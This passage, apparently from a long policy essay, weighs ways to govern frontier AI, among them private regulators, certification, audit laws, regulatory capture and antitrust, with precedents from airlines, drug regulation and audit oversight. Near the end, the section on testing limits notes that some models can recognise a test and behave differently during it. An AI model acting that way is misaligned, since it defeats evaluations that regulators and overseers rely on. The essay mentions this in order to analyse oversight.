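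Victims would bear much of the cost of this arrangement. If a fraudster used a certified model and had no money left, the victims could not seek compensation from the developer. The public benefits only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for that loss.

| | Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Private certification (Ball) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The government sets the required outcomes | The legislature sets the aim of preventing injury and property loss; private bodies write the standards |
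| Who takes part? | Every company in the regulated field | Developers that choose to |
| Who pays? | Companies pay their regulators; the government pays for oversight | Ball sets no fixed rule but expects private funding |
| Who checks the company? | The private regulator it has chosen | The private body that certifies it |
| Who can revoke a licence? | The government | The commission |
| What does the company gain? | A choice among regulators, and possibly one regulator for several countries | Immunity from tort claims over misuse by users |

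### What legislatures have adopted

California has passed a much weaker law based on these ideas. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed a bill called SB 813. The law firm Pillsbury thought the 2025 version might give certified developers a defence in court. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill stalled that year and that Fathom planned a new version with a different kind of legal protection.

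Under the 2026 bill as it stood in July, a seven-member state commission would have published two levels of standards, one for compliance with the law and one for safety well beyond it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards.

On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency, by January 2028, to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. A company may pay the organisation that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require companies to be audited. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't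 settle the case, so companies get far less protection than under the immunity Ball proposed.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

Illinois took the opposite approach and began by placing a duty on companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July, requires major frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to have independent audits every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Companies must publish summaries of the audit reports, and the state attorney general can see the full versions.

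A federal proposal comes closer to combining the two. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire one of these organisations to assess them twice a year, and the centre could refer problems to the attorney general. This resembles Hadfield and Clark's scheme, but the verifiers would check compliance with the Act, while Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would also write their own requirements.

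Other states are considering similar measures. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Ohio also has a proposal for independent verification organisations.

Industry groups have raised objections to California's AI auditing bills that, together, make it hard to know where to begin. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other groups opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing lacked common standards and a framework to hold auditors accountable. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, opposed SB 813. It called a system for approving auditors premature, partly because California had no general requirement for audits. Each objection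 is reasonable alone, but a state that accepted both would have to wait for good auditors before requiring audits, and wait for required audits before approving auditors.

### Shopping for a lenient regulator

The main objection to these schemes is that companies will choose the least demanding private regulator. A strict regulator would lose clients, and the others would learn to be lenient.

Hadfield and Clark take this risk seriously and compare it to the failure of credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and could switch to another agency. Many highly rated securities turned out to be very risky. Hadfield and Clark stress that the agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and that the government had no formal system for overseeing them.

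Hadfield and Clark also blame weak public oversight of private checks for the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator was badly underfunded and relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft. Government inspectors had reported before the crashes that oversight was inadequate.

Their main reply to the objection is that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence would set the level of safety they had to achieve. A regulator that won clients by being lenient would fail to reach that level and lose its licence. Its competitors would also have a reason to report it. And the government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies.

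This reply is most convincing where bad results show up quickly. A government can count car accidents and compare the clients of one regulator with those of another. Regulators are much harder to judge by results when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose the clients of a lenient regulator have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 0.1 percent chance. Over ten years, the lenient regulator has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the strict one about 99 percent. After a decade, both would probably have clean records, even though the lenient regulator is ten times as dangerous.

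The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Five private regulators are easier to supervise than a thousand companies, but perhaps no easier than a handful of developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, since each regulator needs several clients and must be able to lose some. Their approach may therefore suit the many businesses that use AI in banking or hiring better than the few that build the most powerful models.

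Ball proposes a harsher penalty for leniency. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer certified by that body loses its immunity. A developer that chose a lenient body could therefore lose its immunity because another developer certified by that body caused a major harm and the commission found the body negligent. This gives each developer a reason to avoid bodies with a reputation for carelessness.

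Whether this works depends on how likely the commission is to act. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $10 million a year and losing immunity would cost it $100 million. The lenient body is the cheaper choice unless the chance of revocation is above 10 percent a year. That loss would be smaller if the developer could quickly get certified elsewhere.

A commission might also hesitate to revoke a body's licence when it mattered most. If most of the leading developers had chosen the same lenient body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Developers might conclude that they were safer using the same body as most of their competitors, and so have less reason to avoid a lenient one.

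Rules about payment can help only to a degree. California's ban on fees that depend on the result stops a company from buying a particular verdict, but a verifier could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested government funding or a shared fund so that evaluators wouldn't depend financially on any one developer. Even then, a company that chose its own evaluator could look for a lenient one. A public body could assign evaluators instead, but that would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to produce better methods.

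### What the government still has to know

Hadfield and Clark admit that governments would still need technical experts under their scheme. Officials would need them in-house to judge whether private regulators were achieving the required outcomes, and those regulators would have to believe that they could lose their licences. The scheme might reduce the hiring problem, but wouldn't remove it. It also wouldn't help if a government didn't want to regulate the industry.

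The expertise the government needs depends on what it is trying to measure. Checking accident figures takes some skill, but judging whether a red-teaming company would catch a model that could help build a biological weapon takes much more. Officials have to know how such tests can fail, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that reliable tests are still very hard to design.

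The Business Software Alliance raised a related problem with SB 813. The law requires a state agency to consider whether a verifier has enough technical expertise, but doesn't require the verifier to have a record of similar work or independently validated methods. The agency has to decide for itself what good verification looks like. Companies and courts may trust a verifier because the state approved it, so if the agency misjudges what good verification is, the law could make a weak audit more persuasive than it would otherwise have been.

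Private regulators could still reduce the number of experts a government needs, because government staff could review the regulators' methods and samples of their results without testing every model themselves. But the government would have to compete with those regulators, as well as with the AI companies, to hire from the same small group of experts.

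## The case that regulation is itself the route to capture

Private regulators would still need a public body to grant and revoke their licences. Public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as people do in markets, gives a reason to worry that companies could capture this body. The largest companies have the most to gain from influencing it, and if they succeed, they can use its powers against their competitors. Filling a governance vacuum might then do more harm than leaving it unfilled.

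*Law Proofing the Future* disputes that there is a regulatory gap. Courts already apply general laws on fraud, negligence and defective products to new technologies. When Toyota drivers sued over cars that suddenly accelerated, a federal court let the litigation proceed even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the exact software fault. If judges can adapt existing law to AI case by case, there is no need for a new agency that the industry could capture.

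### What industries want from regulators

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler challenged the assumption that governments regulate to correct market failures for the public's benefit. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, although people now closely associate the two.

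The idea grew out of Stigler and Claire Friedland's study of electricity companies. According to ProMarket (2022), they found no evidence that regulation had benefited consumers through lower prices, which raised the question of whom it did benefit.

Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry can be worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it.

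Voters may not stop this, even when they lose more than the industry gains. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $2 a year and earns five companies $20 million each. Consumers lose $200 million and the companies gain $100 million. But no consumer will spend a day fighting over $2, while each company could spend millions on lobbying and still come out ahead.

Officials in this example might understand the industry well. Stigler's theory therefore doesn't depend on companies using their expertise to influence officials, although officials who lacked expertise would be easier to influence.

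### The airlines and their regulator

Critics of AI regulation still cite Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry and fares on US interstate air routes. The columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), writes that the airlines captured the board and that in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline flying the long-distance and busiest routes).

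The historical record largely supports this claim. Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, found that the board had approved no new trunk carrier since the system began in 1938, while mergers had reduced the number from 16 to 10. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter scheduled domestic service and granted none.

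Levine wrote in March 1976, so this evidence covers 38 years. Congress ended most control over entry and fares in 1978. The claim also applies only to trunk carriers. Other airlines had more limited rights to fly local, cargo or charter services, so the board protected the major airlines' main business but did not close the whole industry to others.

The system's origins also fit Stigler's theory. Levine writes that Congress passed the 1938 law largely at the industry's request, to protect existing airlines from new competitors. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) concluded that regulation let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 percent more than they would have without it.

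Yet the airlines did not become especially profitable. Alfred Kahn, in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?*, reports that trunk carriers earned an average return on equity of only 3 percent in the first half of the 1970s. Levine argues that this happened because the board set fares high enough for inefficient airlines to survive and stopped efficient ones from undercutting them. The efficient airlines competed by offering more flights and roomier seats instead. The others had to match them, which raised their costs, so they asked for higher fares and the cycle began again. Planes flew nearly half empty. Much of the benefit went to pilots, aircraft manufacturers and lenders, at passengers' expense.

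The board's history is a better warning against some kinds of AI regulation than others. The board could bar companies from entering the market, but it had no role in safety, which belonged to a separate agency. The closest equivalent in AI would be a licence that developers needed before they could build or sell a model. Erickson fears a similar federal approval process, tied to model size, that Anthropic could pass and startups couldn't. A duty to publish a safety policy or report accidents gives a regulator much less power to keep rivals out.

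The example also ends awkwardly for Stigler's theory, because Congress reversed the capture after four decades by taking away the airlines' protection. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, points out that a good theory of regulation should explain deregulation as well. In one account McDonnell describes, deregulation resulted from congressional hearings that exposed the board's protectionism, along with economists' research and the appointment of reformers such as Kahn, who chaired the board in 1977 and 1978.

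### Who can afford to comply

Even rules that don't require a licence can keep competitors out if complying costs every company about the same. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 25 percent for one with $20 million. The small company might have to close or sell itself to a larger one.

The large company might even profit from the rule. If having fewer rivals raises its sales by 1 percent, it gains $100 million in revenue, or $10 million in profit at a 10 percent margin. That is twice what it spends on compliance. The company would then have a reason to support the rule even if the audits did nothing for safety.

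Erickson prefers product liability for this reason. A large company can easily afford the fixed cost of an audit, but its liability grows with the harm its products do. He notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for audits in an essay that September but left out product liability.

Rules can also favour a company through what they require. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that dominant companies promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors who build their systems differently will struggle to follow them. This could hurt large competitors as well as small ones. Erickson thinks Meta, which has released models for anyone to download, would be the most exposed to an approval process designed around Anthropic's way of working.

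### Exempting small developers

Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts its heaviest duties on those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only these large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The smaller developers it covers still have to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

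The revenue threshold largely removes the disproportionate burden calculated above. If only companies with revenue above $500 million had to pay the $5 million, each would pay less than 1 percent of its revenue, and the $20 million company would pay nothing. Amodei has also asked for such exemptions, and Lawfare describes him as repeatedly stressing that rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier.

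But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before selling anything, and SB 53 would give it the lighter duties. A threshold based only on computing power would treat that laboratory like its established rivals, but it would also cover more small companies as computing became cheaper. Legislators have to choose how much safety to give up for competition, and companies will lobby them over where to set the threshold.

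An exemption for small companies also does not protect a large one from rules modelled on a competitor's practices. Meta, for example, would not qualify because its revenue is far above $500 million. To protect it, legislators would have to let developers meet the same safety goal in different ways.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

A dispute in September 2026 over whether AI companies should slow down together tested the theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators regular access to their work, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed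 to giving outside evaluators this access.

Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

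On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making the subscriptions less valuable. They object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

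*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements and press reports, and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If a court accepts that reasoning, companies may be less willing to ask for permission in public.

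Amodei's supporters can explain the same events as a coordination problem. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, so each keeps going even if all would prefer to slow down. Someone organising a secret cartel would also be unlikely to ask the government publicly for a limited waiver. Altman may also have been right that much of the work needs no exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

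Critics see the slowdown Amodei proposed as a market leader's request for help in keeping its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when he proposed it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel and said that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was not independent of Anthropic. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

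Both readings fit the public evidence, because one agreement could make AI safer and protect the companies that signed it. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as what makes a slowdown possible, while a critic would see it as the reason a slowdown appeals to the leading company.

The terms of an agreement would be a better guide to its effects than the motives behind it. If companies agreed not to release a model until it passed a published safety test, a newcomer whose model passed could still overtake them. An agreement that nobody would release a better model for a year would preserve the current ranking, whether or not it made anyone safer.

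The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected views from antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, such as letters responding to a specific plan. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought that, because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision, courts arguably couldn't weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. In that case, a society of professional engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from unsafe work, and the court rejected the defence.

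So far, the companies haven't got what they asked for. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt in Congress to give them an antitrust exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The request had become one for a broad exemption by the time Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the administration's hostility to it. In November, Amodei set out principles for a federal law, including mandatory audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that they met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

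This is weak evidence against the strongest version of Stigler's theory, in which a powerful industry gets the regulation it wants. We can't tell from a few months of failure what a finished law would look like. The opponents also disagree about what regulation would do. Trump said that strong rules would drive the companies into bankruptcy, while Ferguson's suspicion makes sense only if the companies expect to benefit from regulation.

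### The same worry, different remedies

This argument has much in common with the view that dependence on expertise leads to capture. People in both camps believe that companies shape the rules they ask for. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that established AI companies often write the rules that apply to them. Erickson expects the experts advising a new AI agency to come from nonprofits funded by Anthropic's investors.

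Critics who worry about capture disagree about the remedy. Karpf distrusts Amodei's plan as much as Erickson does, but wants the government to regulate. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that supervisors who work inside banks are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", yet they want rules for safety talks between the companies. Karpf, Hanley and Rao see the danger of capture as a reason to make regulators stronger and more independent, while Erickson and *Law Proofing the Future* argue for relying on courts and general law.

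The choice between liability and a new agency depends partly on how bad the harm could be. Airline passengers overpaid for decades under regulation, but Congress could eventually correct the mistake. Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and they can't make a company pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its victims will recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the company has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Amodei fears that a group of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Liability alone is a weak safeguard if he is right, but if he is wrong, a powerful new agency could do lasting harm to competition for little benefit.

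Wei and colleagues point out that accusations of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. A company that wants no regulation can describe any rule its competitor supports as an attempt to keep rivals out. The accusation may be true, but legislators still have to check what the rule would cost, whom it would exclude and what harm it would prevent. If a company's accusation persuades them to drop a rule that would have served the public, that is also capture by Wei and colleagues' definition.

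## The case that governments can build the capacity they lack

Some people argue that governments know far less about AI than the companies do because of political choices, such as failing to pass technology laws and understaffing agencies, and that better choices could close the gap. Supporters of private regulators and critics of regulation both tend to assume that the gap will last. If it can be closed, governments can break the loop, though this may get harder the longer they wait.

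American politics in 2026 gives this view some support. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described an industry urgently warning about the potential harm of AI while Washington failed to act. Congress already had draft bills, so a lack of drafting expertise wasn't what held it back. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, says in Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026) that he helped members of Congress write several well-regarded bills in earlier attempts to regulate technology, and that none of them became law. In his view, the modern technology industry grew up while the government lacked both the "capacity and desire" to use the laws it had. Hiring more engineers would have added capacity without making the government more willing to use those laws.

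### Setting the terms of use

Kim argues that the government is weak because it was absent when companies built the foundations of AI. The internet's protocols stayed public, so officials could still influence the internet through standards, regulation and government purchasing after many private companies had entered. But AI's commercial value was clear early, and a few companies already had the data and engineers to pursue it, so they moved before governments had worked out how to govern the technology.

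Kim argues from the history of genetically modified crops that governments have not missed their chance. In the 1990s, governments decided which modified organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks to health and ecosystems, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand. They did this without developing any crops of their own.

Kim thinks governments could similarly set conditions for using AI in public services, critical infrastructure, and decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. They could also set standards for what developers disclose about training and testing. Kim admits AI is a harder case, because nobody knows what it will become.

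The history of crop regulation fits Kim's argument better in Europe than in the United States. European law required authorisation before anyone could sell a modified crop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided in 1992 that most foods from modified crops needed no special approval, and invited companies to consult it. Other US agencies controlled field trials and crops that produce their own insecticide.

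A drawback of Europe's stricter approach is that a demand for proof can become close to a ban if officials are never satisfied. European governments blocked new approvals of genetically modified crops for about six years from 1998, and farmers there still grow very few of them.

Limits on use can also fail. US regulators approved a type of maize called StarLink only for animal feed, because they couldn't rule out that it caused allergies. In 2000, laboratory tests commissioned by campaigners found it in taco shells. A government that allowed an AI model only for some purposes would need its own way of detecting other uses.

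### Who has to prove what

The most useful part of the crop comparison is the burden of proof. A regulator that must prove a product dangerous needs to think of the danger, design a test for it, get access to the product and run the test. If the company must prove the product safe, the regulator only has to judge whether the company's evidence is good enough.

Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. In one country, the regulator can block a model only by proving it is dangerous. It proves this for 3 of the 10, so the other 7 go on sale.

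In a second country, nobody can sell a model without a safety study. Suppose a dangerous model can't pass a sound study, so its developer has to submit a flawed one, and reviewers spot the flaws 8 times out of 10. Then only 2 in 10 dangerous models go on sale. Even if these reviewers know no more about AI than their colleagues in the first country, they do better because finding a flaw in a study is easier than discovering an unknown danger, and because a model stays off the market while they have doubts.

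A duty to prove safety also works against a company that never ran the test. If the company only had to disclose existing results, it could say it had none.

This protection delays some safe products. If 9 of the 90 safe models came with flawed studies and reviewers caught 8 in 10 of those too, they would hold back about 7 harmless products. The benefit also depends on having a good test. If the best possible study missed half of the dangerous models, five would pass honestly and reviewers would miss one of the other five. Six dangerous models would then go on sale, only one fewer than the seven in the first country.

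### Regulatory debt and a new agency

Programmers use "technical debt" to describe the quick fixes that pile up in software until each new feature takes longer to build than the last. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the idea to government in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Regulatory debt builds up when a government handles new technologies with laws written for other purposes and industries. They argue that the United States never properly regulated the markets AI now relies on, including cloud computing, search engines, app stores and the trade in personal data. A law that covered only a few frontier developers would leave those markets as they are.

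They see the government's recent actions on AI as further quick fixes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government clearly had power over a frontier developer, but it exercised that power through a trade law, without the public procedure that an AI safety statute could have set out.

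Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect personal data and prepare for the next technology. A permanent agency could keep experienced staff from one technology to the next. That would directly address the last step of the loop, in which public capacity declines because nobody uses it.

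Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, puts more weight on existing laws. She urged the government to use them against the AI giants in an op-ed, which she discussed in an interview with Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026), *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*. Ramzanali and Lenhart would call heavy reliance on old laws part of the problem, but the two positions are compatible because an agency can enforce an old law while Congress writes a better one. Khan has also called on Congress to help regulate AI.

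A new agency would face its own difficulties. In *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) count more than 20 works that propose or analyse such an agency, but they list how to avoid capture as an open question. They also ask how an agency could keep working through changes of administration, whether industry fees should fund it, and how to design it now that US courts defer less to agencies' reading of the law.

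*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standards and auditing because the White House might control a new regulator. This is a serious objection to creating an agency, which could be free of industry influence and still drop an investigation because the president liked the company.

### Wheeler's case against self-regulation

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, has long argued for a dedicated regulator. In September 2026, he judged current efforts by whether they would make AI laboratories take decisions in the public interest (Wheeler, 2026, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). A month later, he objected that the White House accord with AI companies let them define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact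 is not enough*). A company could keep every promise in such an accord and still avoid scrutiny of whatever it had left out.

Wheeler had set out an alternative that July in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). At the G7 summit in June, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for a US-led standards body. Wheeler would accept the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the resulting standards are enforceable.

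Wheeler points out that industry standards usually deal with technical matters, such as how AI agents communicate with each other, and seldom with the effects on people. They also don't normally stop a company from using its control of computing power against competitors. If governments settled for technical standards, companies would get the uniform rules they want, and governments would only appear to be doing something. Wheeler prefers the model of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted in financial markets.

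Hassabis later proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Without a similar law and agency behind it, an AI version would have much less to enforce. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that industry funding would recreate the conflict of interest that undermined trust in credit ratings in 2008.

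Some people who want stronger public oversight don't want developers to have to prove safety before release. Wheeler (2024), in *Licensing AI is not the answer*, calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, though he wants a regulator to develop and enforce standards. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, reject both industry-led self-regulation and strict approval before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but recommends laying much of the groundwork before requiring it for frontier models.

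### Drug regulation after thalidomide

Governments rarely regulate a technology before businesses start selling it. In *Harnessing AI for Global Good*, Wheeler (2025) names nuclear power as the only modern exception. So the more relevant precedents are industries that governments brought under control late.

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. Congress changed this after a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Manufacturers then had to send the FDA an application with safety evidence before selling a new drug, but the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Manufacturers still didn't have to show that the drug worked, and they could give unapproved drugs to doctors for experimental use with little supervision.

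In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before and was one of only seven doctors reviewing drugs there full-time. Kelsey thought the company's safety data were inadequate, though she did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. Each time she returned the application as incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted. She still had not approved the drug in November 1961, when doctors linked it to severe malformations in newborn babies and the German manufacturer withdrew it.

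More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with such malformations. The drug never went on sale in the United States, but Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for experimental use. The FDA learned of 17 affected American babies, some of them exposed through those tablets.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices. His bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. That October, President Kennedy signed a law that left out most of Kefauver's measures on prices but greatly strengthened the FDA. Manufacturers had to prove that a drug worked through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". A drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had run out of time. The FDA also gained control over human trials and more power to inspect factories.

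The law required the FDA to re-examine the drugs it had cleared since 1938, which was far more work than its own staff could handle. In 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which assembled panels of outside experts. By 1984 the FDA had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Those drugs had been on the market for years, so the companies' own standards had evidently not been enough to keep ineffective products from being sold.

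The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Other researchers thought much of the decline had other causes, since fewer new drugs were also appearing in other countries. Still, patients can die while waiting for a good drug, and those deaths are harder to count than the people harmed by an unsafe one.

Later critics worried more about the FDA's closeness to the industry. Congress had paid for drug reviews through the general budget, but in 1992 it let the agency charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. Those fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the drug programme's cost. In 1995, the FDA approved a label for the opioid OxyContin stating that its slow release was "believed to reduce" its potential for abuse, although no clinical study had shown this. The official who oversaw the review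 later worked for the manufacturer. This doesn't prove that the fees or the official's later job caused the decision, but the FDA's expertise and strong legal powers didn't prevent a serious mistake.

### Audit oversight after Enron

US law has required independent audits of public companies' accounts since the 1930s. For most of that time, the accounting profession wrote the auditing standards and large firms reviewed each other's work. A Public Oversight Board monitored these reviews, but it relied on the profession for funding and couldn't punish anyone.

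In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit it and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Within weeks, Deloitte, another big accounting firm, completed a review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. The Senate was already working on a reform bill when WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, revealed a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud in June 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month.

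The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Any firm that audits American public companies must register with the board, which sets auditing standards and can fine firms or ban them from this work. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget.

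Congress also tried to protect the board's funding and its ability to hire. Public companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on donations from auditors or a yearly vote in Congress. Because its employees aren't civil servants, it can offer salaries closer to those at accounting firms. The same flexibility on pay would help an AI regulator hire engineers away from frontier developers.

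The board's inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and, without redoing them in full, check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence to support their conclusions. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they inspected. The inspectors often pick risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, the result suggests that two decades of inspections had exposed many more problems than they had fixed.

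Critics also object that the board must keep some of its criticisms of a firm private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The movement of staff between the board and the firms it inspects caused a worse failure. Former board employees, and one who still worked there, gave KPMG confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

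The board also has opponents in Congress. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. Public capacity can shrink after a government has built it.

In both histories, a scandal rescued a bill that someone had already begun to write. Proposals for an AI agency are therefore more useful than their current prospects suggest. But drugs and auditing are both successes, so we can't infer from them how often governments catch up. As Ramzanali points out, years of scandals over social media and privacy produced no comparable federal law.

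### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug stays the same after approval, and accountants largely agree on what a company's books should contain. AI developers, by contrast, may replace a model within months or connect it to new tools that change what it can do. A year-long review might end just as the developer retires the model.

Faster testing could solve part of this problem. If a model completes 30,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure, a regulator could be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below 1 in 10,000. A developer might run these trials in a few days and repeat them for each major version, whereas a drug trial with 30,000 patients could take years.

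However, tests show only how a model behaves under the conditions tested, which is an important limit. Users may deliberately look for situations that the tests missed, and some models, unlike a pill, can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Developers also don't fully understand their models, so they may not know which tests to run.

The usual reply is that a regulator can require evidence without being able to produce it. The FDA doesn't conduct most of the drug trials it relies on, and its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market without knowing what was wrong with it. A regulator can also bring in outside reviewers, as the FDA did in 1966. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that cybersecurity companies, audit firms and evaluators such as METR already have much of the relevant expertise, but that a system requiring their work is missing.

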